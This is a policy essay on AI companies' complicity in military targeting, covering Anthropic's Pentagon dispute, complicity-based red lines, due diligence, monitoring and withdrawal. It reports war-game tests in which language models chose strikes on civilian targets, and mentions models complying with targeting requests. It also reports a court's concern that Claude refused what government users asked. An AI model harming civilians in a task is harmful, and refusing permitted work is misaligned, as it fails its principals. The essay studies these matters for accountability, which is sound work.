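| A drone finds and destroys an enemy tank in an empty desert without anyone's approval | Yes | No |

The fourth case resembles how Israeli intelligence officers told the Associated Press they used Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's surveillance line protects only Americans, so it would not have covered this case. The last case shows that the autonomy line is too broad, because it forbids some attacks that wrong nobody.

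In June, the Tech Justice Law Project and its partners argued to the court in *Anthropic v. DOW* that the military's use of Claude would enable serious violations even with Anthropic's protections in place, and that the laws of war bind both the company and the military whatever limits they negotiate. Batt, who works for the project, adds in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (2026) that Anthropic's employees could face prosecution. In Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), Batt also points out that the company's limits would permit mass surveillance of non-citizens inside the United States.

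The groups are right that respecting these lines doesn't make a strike lawful. Their claim that American officers are approving targets without checking them remains unproved. They also criticize the autonomy line a little too harshly, since it at least keeps a person in the process who could refuse an unlawful order.

The civil society statement that Amnesty published on 16 June goes much further. Its signatories ask companies not to enter or fulfil contracts with military agencies "that commit possible violations of international law". They ask governments to stop using AI, including language models, in targeting, and to disclose how they already use it in war. They reject the idea that a "human in the loop" or technical guardrails can currently make such systems acceptable.

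This would keep a provider from becoming complicit, but "possible violations" is too low a bar. Nearly every army in a long war faces credible accusations, even one defending its country against an invasion. On a literal reading, a company couldn't sell such an army a translation tool for its hospitals. It is easier to defend the statement's rule that companies must not sign contracts if they "cannot meaningfully prevent or mitigate" the risk of contributing to abuses. That rule is a serious challenge to Anthropic, which agreed to supply a model without being able to see how the military used it.

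The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause bears more directly on complicity than Anthropic's red lines do. It doesn't cover killing a family at home, so a commander who used the model for this would exceed what the contract allows. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. The clause's weakness is that the customer judges its own conduct. Military lawyers may approve an unlawful practice, and a provider would probably wait a long time for them to call it unlawful. Under the standard in Article 16, the clause also wouldn't protect a provider that knows the facts.

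### Who decides how a country fights

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Behind the insult is a democratic argument that deserves an answer:

1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide when and how the country fights.
2. A company that forbids some lawful uses of a product the military depends on takes part of that decision for itself.
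3. Nobody elected the company's executives, and voters can't remove them.
4. So a company that supplies the military should allow every lawful use.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in its view a company can't expect to embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

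Anthropic accepts the first premise, that military decisions belong to the government. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Institute for Human Rights and Business agrees in *Anthropic's line in the sand* that decisions about war belong to governments, but wants the company to align its policies with international law. The D.C. Circuit's majority also relied on this premise. It acknowledged competing risks in using AI and wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

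The premise is right, but it doesn't entitle a government to act unlawfully. Winning an election doesn't give anyone the authority to commit war crimes, which Congress has made federal offences. The objection is therefore much stronger against the lines Anthropic chose than against lines that forbid only unlawful attacks. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare ruled out some uses that American law allows and that an elected government could reasonably want.

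The second premise fails because refusing to help with an action is different from deciding whether it happens. A doctor who won't take part in executions doesn't decide who is executed, and the state can look for someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them.

Individuals refuse this kind of work too. More than 560 Google employees signed a letter in April asking the company to keep its AI out of classified military operations. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that one of the company's directors resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Few people would say that resigning gave the director control of the armed forces. It is hard to see why people should lose the right to withhold their labour when they exercise it together through a company.

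A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a company has power that one employee lacks. Claude was for a time the only leading model on the classified networks, and replacing it took months, so a refusal could have left the military without a tool it needed during a war. That risk is a good reason for the military to have several suppliers and for a provider to give plenty of warning, but it doesn't justify making the provider accept every use, because the department took Claude with both restrictions already in the usage policy. If the country needs a particular company's work, Congress can require it by law, and courts can review how officials use that law.

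Some limits would amount to a veto, so that charge needs a separate answer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, the government's lawyer said the military feared "an operational veto" and restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess operations.

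A ban that both sides agree to in advance isn't a veto, because commanders know about it when they plan. Anthropic came closest to a veto with its reported offer to consider real-time exceptions to a red line. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but this arrangement would have interfered more than a flat prohibition. An operation that needed an exception would have gone ahead only if a company executive approved it, a condition that an elected government should not accept.

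Hidden refusals are also a reasonable worry. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. Providers can address this by telling customers what a model will refuse and letting them test it before use. A commander who then relies on the model for a task it is known to refuse has made a planning mistake.

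The third premise is true, but it is equally true of every other military contractor. Voters don't need to remove a supplier's executives if the government they elected can stop buying from the supplier. For this reason, Judge Lin's distinction between choosing another vendor and punishing the first one seems right. A company's right to refuse is worth little if the punishment for refusing would put it out of business. Anthropic says the D.C. Circuit designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In its request for a rehearing, it warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

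### Four lines based on complicity

An accomplice to a war crime contributes substantially to it and knows about it. Red lines that track these two tests would limit the kinds of help most closely connected with unlawful killing, and would require the provider to stop helping once it knows. They could read as follows:

1. The customer will not use the model to find, select or rank for attack any person or object that the laws of war protect from attack. Nor will it use the model to select a whole category of people or objects without assessing each one.
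2. The customer will not attack a target that the model has proposed until a person has made and recorded every feasible check, using information recent enough to show what the target is now. A wish to go faster does not make a check unfeasible.
3. Once credible evidence shows that a unit uses the model in unlawful attacks, the provider will give that unit no new version, renewed access or technical help until the military shows that the practice has stopped. The provider may still supply a correction that is likely to reduce harm to civilians.
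4. The provider's staff will not adapt a model to select targets unless they know what kinds of target the unit is looking for and how it checks them.

The first red line covers target selection, the help that is easiest to connect with a particular killing. This line is hardest to apply when the customer changes its definitions. The Tech Justice Law Project cites reporting by +972 Magazine that an Israeli AI system marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. A military source said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

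The line refers to the laws of war rather than the customer's labels because an army could insist that all these people were fighters. Police and civil defence workers are normally civilians, though an individual officer may also belong to an armed group. The second sentence of the line matters most here because it forbids adding all of them to a target list at once. It would also forbid targeting every power plant in Iran, as Trump threatened to do. One plant may be a lawful target because it supplies a radar network, but listing every plant in a country does not establish that each one is lawful to attack.

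The second line comes from the knowledge test, because a provider that knows officers approve a fallible model's suggestions without reading them can expect unlawful strikes to follow. The line requires "feasible" checks because the time available and the time needed both vary. A fixed minimum time would be easier to audit, but half an hour is far too long when a patrol is under mortar fire and may be too short when the target is a warehouse next to a clinic.

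The strike on the school in Minab shows why the line also has to mention recent information. An officer who carefully read an old file would have made a check, but that check would not have satisfied the proposed wording, because newer satellite images contradicted the file. If Claude proposed the target, which nobody has shown, the strike would have crossed this line but neither of Anthropic's.

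The third line reflects the rule that a provider can become an accomplice only through help it gives after learning of a crime. Suppose a model sometimes mistakes schools for barracks, a unit has bombed several schools as a result, and the provider has an update that fixes the fault. Withholding the update to punish the unit would endanger more children. If the unit were instead hunting officers' families, a more accurate model would help it find them. The exception for corrections distinguishes these cases because the update probably reduces harm to civilians in the first and increases it in the second. The exception works less well if greater accuracy also leads the careless unit to strike far more often, because the provider would then have to estimate both effects.

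This line leaves the deployed model running, so it doesn't give the company a veto. It does require a judgement about what is unlawful, which the Pentagon would say its own lawyers should make. They should make it for the Pentagon's conduct, but anyone who might be an accomplice has to judge whether to go on helping, and the provider's judgement here governs only its own help.

The fourth line concerns engineers, whose work can bring a provider closest to a unit's crimes. Secrecy makes this line difficult to apply. A unit might ask an engineer to find out why a model keeps missing certain "locations of interest" without saying what they are. They could be missile launchers or family homes, so the engineer would have to decline until someone with authority explained. Some units will refuse to explain and find another supplier. In another respect, the line is less restrictive than Anthropic's.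 It would let an engineer improve a system that shoots down attacking drones without human approval, because the targets are known and unoccupied.

None of the four lines deals with an illegal war. The law on aggression almost never applies to suppliers, and a government won't sign a clause that lets a contractor declare its war illegal. The democratic objection is also strongest here, because people elect governments to make decisions like whether to fight at all. But a provider that believes a war is unjust may have a moral reason to stop supplying it, even if every strike obeys the laws of war. It can act on that belief by declining the next contract, much as an employee can resign.

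A customer that wants only lawful uses could accept the first red line without losing any of them. The second adds little more than a written record to the customer's existing duty to take precautions, and the last two restrict the provider's own work. The Pentagon might still reject these terms. If it treated the provider's insistence on them as another supply chain risk, the provider's good motives would be no defence under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law.

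## Due diligence, monitoring and withdrawal

A provider can promise to stop helping a unit once credible evidence shows that the unit is committing crimes, but the promise has little effect if the provider never looks for such evidence. Looking for it is part of due diligence, the continuing work of finding, preventing and answering for harm connected with one's business. This is hard to do on a classified network, where the customer holds nearly all the evidence and may see the provider's questions as a threat.

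### Causing, contributing and being linked

The main international standard is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding. Under them, every company should respect human rights whether or not its government does, and should respect the laws of war during armed conflict. A company's response to a harm should depend on how it is involved.

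| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Should it help repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A contractor's own staff choose a family's house and fly a drone into it | Stop | Yes |
| Contributing | A provider's engineers tune a model to find officers' families, and soldiers kill them | Stop contributing, and use its influence to reduce any harm that remains | Yes |
| Directly linked | An army buys a model through an integrator and uses it around an unlawful strike, without the provider having contributed | Use its influence to prevent further harm, and consider leaving if that fails | Not required, though it may |

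*Geopolitics and conflict*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May based on UN guidance, suggests two questions for classifying a company's involvement in a harm. The first is whether the company's activities increase the risk of the harm, and the second is whether they would be enough to cause it on their own. A provider contributes to unlawful strikes if its model makes them more likely but an army is still needed to carry them out. Neither answer depends on what the company knew, so a provider can contribute in this sense without being an accomplice under criminal law.

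A company can also move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it by failing to act. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, gave this advice about banks in 2017 and described the categories as a continuum. In a passage quoted by BankTrack, the campaign group that had asked for the advice, OHCHR said that a bank linked to an abuse through its lending may come to contribute if it "over time fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent or reduce the abuse. A working group on banking, whose report IMVO Convenanten publishes in the Netherlands, likewise treated poor due diligence as an omission that can facilitate harm.

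Inaction can deepen a company's involvement in harm because the company may carry on doing business as before. A bank that ignores warnings, for example, usually keeps lending. Suppose a provider reads in March that a military unit is using its model to bomb homes, asks nobody about it, and delivers a new version in June. By June it is contributing to the harm, but it might have remained only linked to it if it had questioned the military, withheld the new version and pressed for changes. The argument is weaker against a publisher of open weights that has supplied nothing since the warning, because it has no continuing service to stop.

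### Stricter care in war

The UN expects companies to do more due diligence in places at war, recovering from war or at high risk of it. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), starts from the view that business is never neutral in a conflict, so companies should study how they affect the fighting as well as how it affects them. UNDP's *Training Facilitation Guide* (2026) breaks this into steps: analysing the conflict, working out how the company's activities interact with it, finding out whose rights are at risk, and then acting on the findings and continuing to monitor.

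To analyse the conflict, a provider should learn how its customer fights, including who approves targets, how old the target files are and what happens after a strike kills civilians. It then needs to work out what its model changes, such as how many targets a unit can propose in a day or how many analysts see each one. The Guiding Principles also call for consulting the people at risk. A company can't ask parents in Minab about a classified targeting system, so it would have to consult independent experts and human rights defenders instead, as the principles allow.

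Companies should repeat their assessments before a major decision, such as a product launch, and when conditions change. For Anthropic, the outbreak of war in February 2026 called for a new assessment, and so did the first reports from Minab.

Some of the evidence is public. Shoker and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's own report that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. A provider can see from this, without reading any prompts, that its customer is losing the people who work on preventing civilian deaths.

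Selling through an integrator makes due diligence harder, but doesn't remove the need for it. CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* notes that technology companies often can't see who ends up using their products, so they need their sales partners to address the risks too. Anthropic would have needed Palantir to pass on its questions and relay the answers. The best time to arrange this is before signing, when the provider can still ask for access in return for its model.

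### Leverage

A company has leverage over whoever is causing the harm if it can change their wrongful practices, even if it doesn't control them. A provider that can't shut down a deployed model may still have leverage because the military wants the next version, needs the provider's engineers, or doesn't want the provider to complain to Congress.

A provider has less leverage when the customer can easily go elsewhere, as the Pentagon now can. The Guiding Principles suggest that a company with too little leverage try to increase it by offering help or working with others. A provider could offer to train officers to spot the model's mistakes, and several providers could support the same standard for reporting such mistakes, as far as competition law allows.

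If the company still can't change anything, it should consider ending the relationship. The more severe the abuse, the sooner it should leave if nothing improves. The principles recognise that leaving is harder when a relationship is "crucial", but their example is a company that depends on a product or service it can't get elsewhere. An army that is only a well-paying customer doesn't fit that example. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing to address the abuse, and should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying.

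### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show that a company can learn a lot about a customer without reading its data, but can also miss a lot. Microsoft's first review drew on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, and by May 2025 it had found no evidence that the company's technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

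On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the unit was Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence, and three sources from the unit said it had used the recordings to plan air strikes. Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

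In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The reviewers did not open the military's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands by Israel's defence ministry. On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, to ensure that its services weren't used for mass surveillance of civilians.

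Microsoft kept most of the relationship. Smith, the company's president, said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) adds that Office and Windows licences continued.

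Business records were good evidence in this case because a population's phone calls take up enormous storage space. The Decoder cites leaked documents that referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Dutch servers, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. But a request to find one family's address in a few intercepted messages would cost almost nothing and look like any other request on the bill. Microsoft's method could therefore reveal a surveillance programme but would probably miss the killing of officers' families.

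The first review also shows the danger of relying on staff close to the customer. IHRB reports that some engineers in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, apparently knew what the data was for, and that executives later had to consider that staff might have hidden information from them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get itself. Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, clearer guidance for employees with security clearances, and a channel for any employee to report concerns anonymously.

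The withdrawal probably didn't protect many Palestinians. In an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, an Israeli security official said the withdrawal would not damage the military's capabilities. Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the army from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon. But the Guiding Principles require a contributor to stop its own contribution even when the abuse continues elsewhere, and Microsoft did stop supplying the services it had identified. Outsiders can't judge whether it stopped enough of them. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings, and the summary that followed gave few new details.

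### Is it safer not to know?

Because complicity usually requires knowledge and monitoring produces it, a cautious lawyer might advise a provider not to monitor at all. In a hypothetical example that shows the appeal of this advice, three companies each supply a similar military unit, and each unit carries out five unlawful strikes a month with the help of its supplier's model.

| Company | What it does | Strikes it helped with | Strikes it knowingly helped with |
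|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never looks, and stops when a newspaper exposes the unit after 24 months | 120 | 0 |
| B | Monitors, finds the strikes after three months and stops at once | 15 | 0 |
| C | Monitors, finds the strikes after three months and argues about them for six more before stopping | 45 | 30 |

A test based on actual knowledge exposes only company C to liability, although company A helped with far more killings. The doctrine of wilful blindness closes part of this gap, but it wouldn't apply if A signed a contract without monitoring rights before it suspected anything.

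Company A's strategy is still risky, because a journalist, a UN investigator or one of its own engineers may give it credible evidence at any time. It will then have to decide what to do without records that might clear it. The Guiding Principles say that due diligence should help a company show it took every reasonable step, but doesn't guarantee protection from liability. A's position is already morally bad, because it sold a product for selecting targets and decided not to find out which ones its customer selected.

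The example of Company B shows that the danger comes from continuing to help after learning of crimes, not from monitoring itself. A provider can reduce this danger by deciding in advance who will receive reports, giving that person the authority to stop deliveries, and setting a deadline for deciding whether to do so. It also needs to limit the reports to things it can check, because thousands of vague warnings about prompts that mention houses would raise many suspicions it couldn't resolve.

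Lawmakers could also change the incentives with a rule like France's 2017 duty of vigilance law, which requires large companies to look for serious human rights risks in their operations and established business relationships, and to act on them. Under such a rule, company A would be at fault for not looking, even if a prosecutor could not prove what it suspected.

### When oversight looks like a threat

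A provider that wants to monitor its model may alarm the customer. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic first relied on the idea that the company had secret access to its deployed models. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic had no such access, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

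Michael's memo also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. But due diligence requires a supplier to ask questions if it hears that the military may have used its model in a raid.

The military has good reasons to be wary of letting a provider monitor prompts or shut off a model remotely. A prompt can reveal a target, a source or a plan, and foreign spies could steal any copy stored in California. Even the number of prompts could be revealing if analysts suddenly began asking about a single port. A remote off switch would be dangerous even if the company were trustworthy, because a hacker might gain control of it.

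Most of these dangers come from giving the provider immediate access or the ability to interfere. Someone who reads records three months later, inside a secure building, can't stop an operation and is much less likely to reveal one. A provider should therefore ask for delayed, read-only oversight and leave control of the running model with the military.

### Monitoring on a classified network

Five arrangements could give a provider useful information, or a chance to act on it, without letting it read live prompts.

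| Arrangement | What it would reveal | What it could miss | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs kept by the customer | What analysts asked, what the model answered and how long an officer took to approve a target | Anything that happens outside the system | The military and the integrator |
| Auditors with security clearances | Whether a unit checks its targets as the contract requires | Rare crimes, and units they aren't allowed to visit | The military, which must also clear the auditors |
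| Incident reports | Errors that the military has noticed, such as a mistranslation that put someone on a target list | Errors nobody noticed, and crimes that a unit hides | The military |
| Time-limited licences | Nothing directly, but the provider can require answers before each renewal | Whatever the customer leaves out of its answers | Provider, integrator and military |
| Suspension on agreed triggers | Nothing directly, but it settles in advance what evidence will stop further help | Crimes that don't meet the trigger | Provider, integrator and military |

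Logs should come first because the other arrangements depend on them. An officer can't report that a model contributed to a wrongful death if nobody recorded whether the unit used it. The military could let an auditor check the risk scores that Claude Gov already records against the prompts. The auditor could then give Anthropic only the totals, such as the number of prompts in which users asked for help selecting people as targets and how many of those targets had a recorded check.

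Auditors could read a random sample of files rather than all of them. If officers skipped the required check on 2 per cent of targets, a sample of 200 files would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one such case. If they skipped it on 0.1 per cent, the chance would be only 18 per cent. Audits are therefore better at finding habitual violations than isolated crimes. Auditors would also have to choose the sample themselves, because a commander could leave out the worst unit.

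The Pentagon's inspector general already has investigators with security clearances and could do this work. But the office belongs to the department it would audit, and President Trump dismissed its previous head in January 2025. A panel of retired military judges that the provider and the Pentagon appoint together would be more independent, though the Pentagon could still deny its members clearances.

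A time-limited licence should expire under the terms of the contract, not through a software timer that turns the model off during a battle. Renewing it would be a new decision to help, which might expose the provider to more legal risk than a permanent licence would, but a provider that wants leverage should accept that risk.

Suspension is the most contentious arrangement because somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The panel could decide, since the military may never find against itself and the Pentagon will call it a veto if the provider decides. Triggers could include a military investigation that finds a pattern of unchecked targets, or a UN report whose evidence the panel can confirm. The suspension would cover only new help to the unit concerned, so it wouldn't interrupt an operation.

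A sensible minimum would be logs, independent auditors and a suspension clause. The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract may already provide for something similar. The Pentagon has shown little sign of accepting such terms from a single company, so Congress may have to require them, or several providers may have to ask for them together.

### Testing before supply

Testing a model before a military uses it can find some problems that monitoring would find only during use, when people may already have died. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were widely available at the time. All three are now well behind the leading models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later tests can build on the method.

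Each simulation had six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, including diplomacy and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 per model. For each model, ten were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

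Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes in each simulation. To measure tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall also scored each kind of strike by its expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge scored 5, a refugee camp 86 and a hospital 210. Drinkall reports the average score of the strikes a model chose and the average of the highest score in each simulation.

| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
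|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations and accepted more civilian harm towards the end. Gemini chose civilian strikes in five simulations, about 27 in total or 5.4 per simulation. Llama chose them in 20 simulations, about 104 in total or 5.2 per simulation. A buyer who looked only at the average across all simulations would miss that Gemini attacked civilian targets much less often than Llama, but chose about as many strikes when it did.

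The numbers are weak evidence of how a model would behave in Maven. Half of the actions on the list were attacks, which may have encouraged violence. But a model picking three actions at random every turn would have made about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so all three models struck civilians far less often than chance would predict. There was no human comparison, and the models played whole governments instead of advising an officer. The sample was also small, and for civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable.

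In the 2026 Vals AI test, researchers asked models directly to find targets, and the models usually complied. Drinkall describes a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful orders and measured how often they refused. Refusing unlawful orders is useful, but it wouldn't have helped at Minab, where the file described a school as a naval facility, so the request would have looked lawful.

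None of these tests includes the officer who reads the model's answer. In August 2026, Shoker and Dorsey argued that this gap leaves states unable to show that their targeting systems allow enough human judgement. AI companies largely set their own safety tests, and new laws often copy the companies' priorities. An Illinois bill, for example, requires companies to assess catastrophic risks, a category that has usually covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not software that helps choose targets. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove that a system can operate within the law before using it.

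The Pentagon says that new tools, including an addition to Maven that maps the civilian surroundings of a target, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster checks aren't necessarily better. They also point out that technology which makes more precautions feasible can raise the standard the law expects of militaries.

Full proof that an AI system is safe may be too much to ask for. Human Rights Watch notes that simulations give only a partial picture of how a system will fail, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. It also rejects using a system first and withdrawing it if it goes wrong, since the army would then be testing it on real people. A more realistic requirement is that the army check whether the system is worse than its existing methods, which it can do even if it can't prove those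 methods are safe.

Such a test could use 200 realistic target files, 20 of them out of date as the Minab file was. Some officers would review them with the model and others without it, at the pace of a real campaign. If officers working alone caught 16 of the outdated files and those using the model caught 10, the system wouldn't be ready for use at that pace. The military would have to run the test, but it could do so during an exercise and give the provider the results without revealing any real target. A provider could make this a condition of supply.

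### Leaving

If monitoring reveals crimes and the provider's leverage doesn't stop them, the provider should withdraw. Under the Guiding Principles, it should first consider what harm its withdrawal might do. B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving*, written for companies in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, describes the task as reducing the harm of exit without becoming complicit by staying.

A provider that withdraws its model in the middle of a war can cause deaths. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes a week, and 1 per cent of them are unlawful when its analysts use a model they know well. If the provider withdraws overnight and the share rises to 3 per cent for four weeks while the analysts learn to use a replacement, the unit carries out 12 unlawful strikes instead of four. Letting analysts try the new model alongside the old one for a month might prevent most of the extra eight.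 Other people may also depend on the service, for example if it translates warnings about incoming missiles.

This argument supports a handover only when most of the unit's work is lawful. If a unit is using the model to kill officers' families, a smooth handover helps it continue killing them. The provider should stop helping that unit at once and should not help prepare a replacement. The provider can still support a hospital or an air defence crew elsewhere in the same army, much as Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work when it cut off the surveillance services.

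A provider withdrawing from a lawful military customer should set an end date and keep to it, because a military at war can always cite another operation as a reason for delay. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a useful model only in that it included a six-month phase-out and an offer of help from Amodei. But Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it wasn't helpful, so the handover was hardly voluntary. A contract that sets out the notice period and the help each side owes would be better than negotiating under threat.

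How quickly a provider's withdrawal takes effect depends on how it supplied the model. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, so it may need to give lawful users notice. A provider that can't take back a deployed model can only stop delivering new versions and recall its engineers, which at least spares the customer a sudden failure.

Before leaving, the provider should tell the military about any dangerous faults it has found, unless the information would help a unit commit crimes. It should also preserve its own records and ask the military to preserve its logs. The Guardian reported that, soon after the story came out, the Israeli phone data appeared to have been moved out of the country where Microsoft stored it, which could make it harder for European investigators to obtain.

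Under the Guiding Principles, a provider should help repair the harm from strikes it contributed to, even after it withdraws. It could pay towards compensation for the victims' families and give investigators whatever records it can lawfully share about which units used its model and when.
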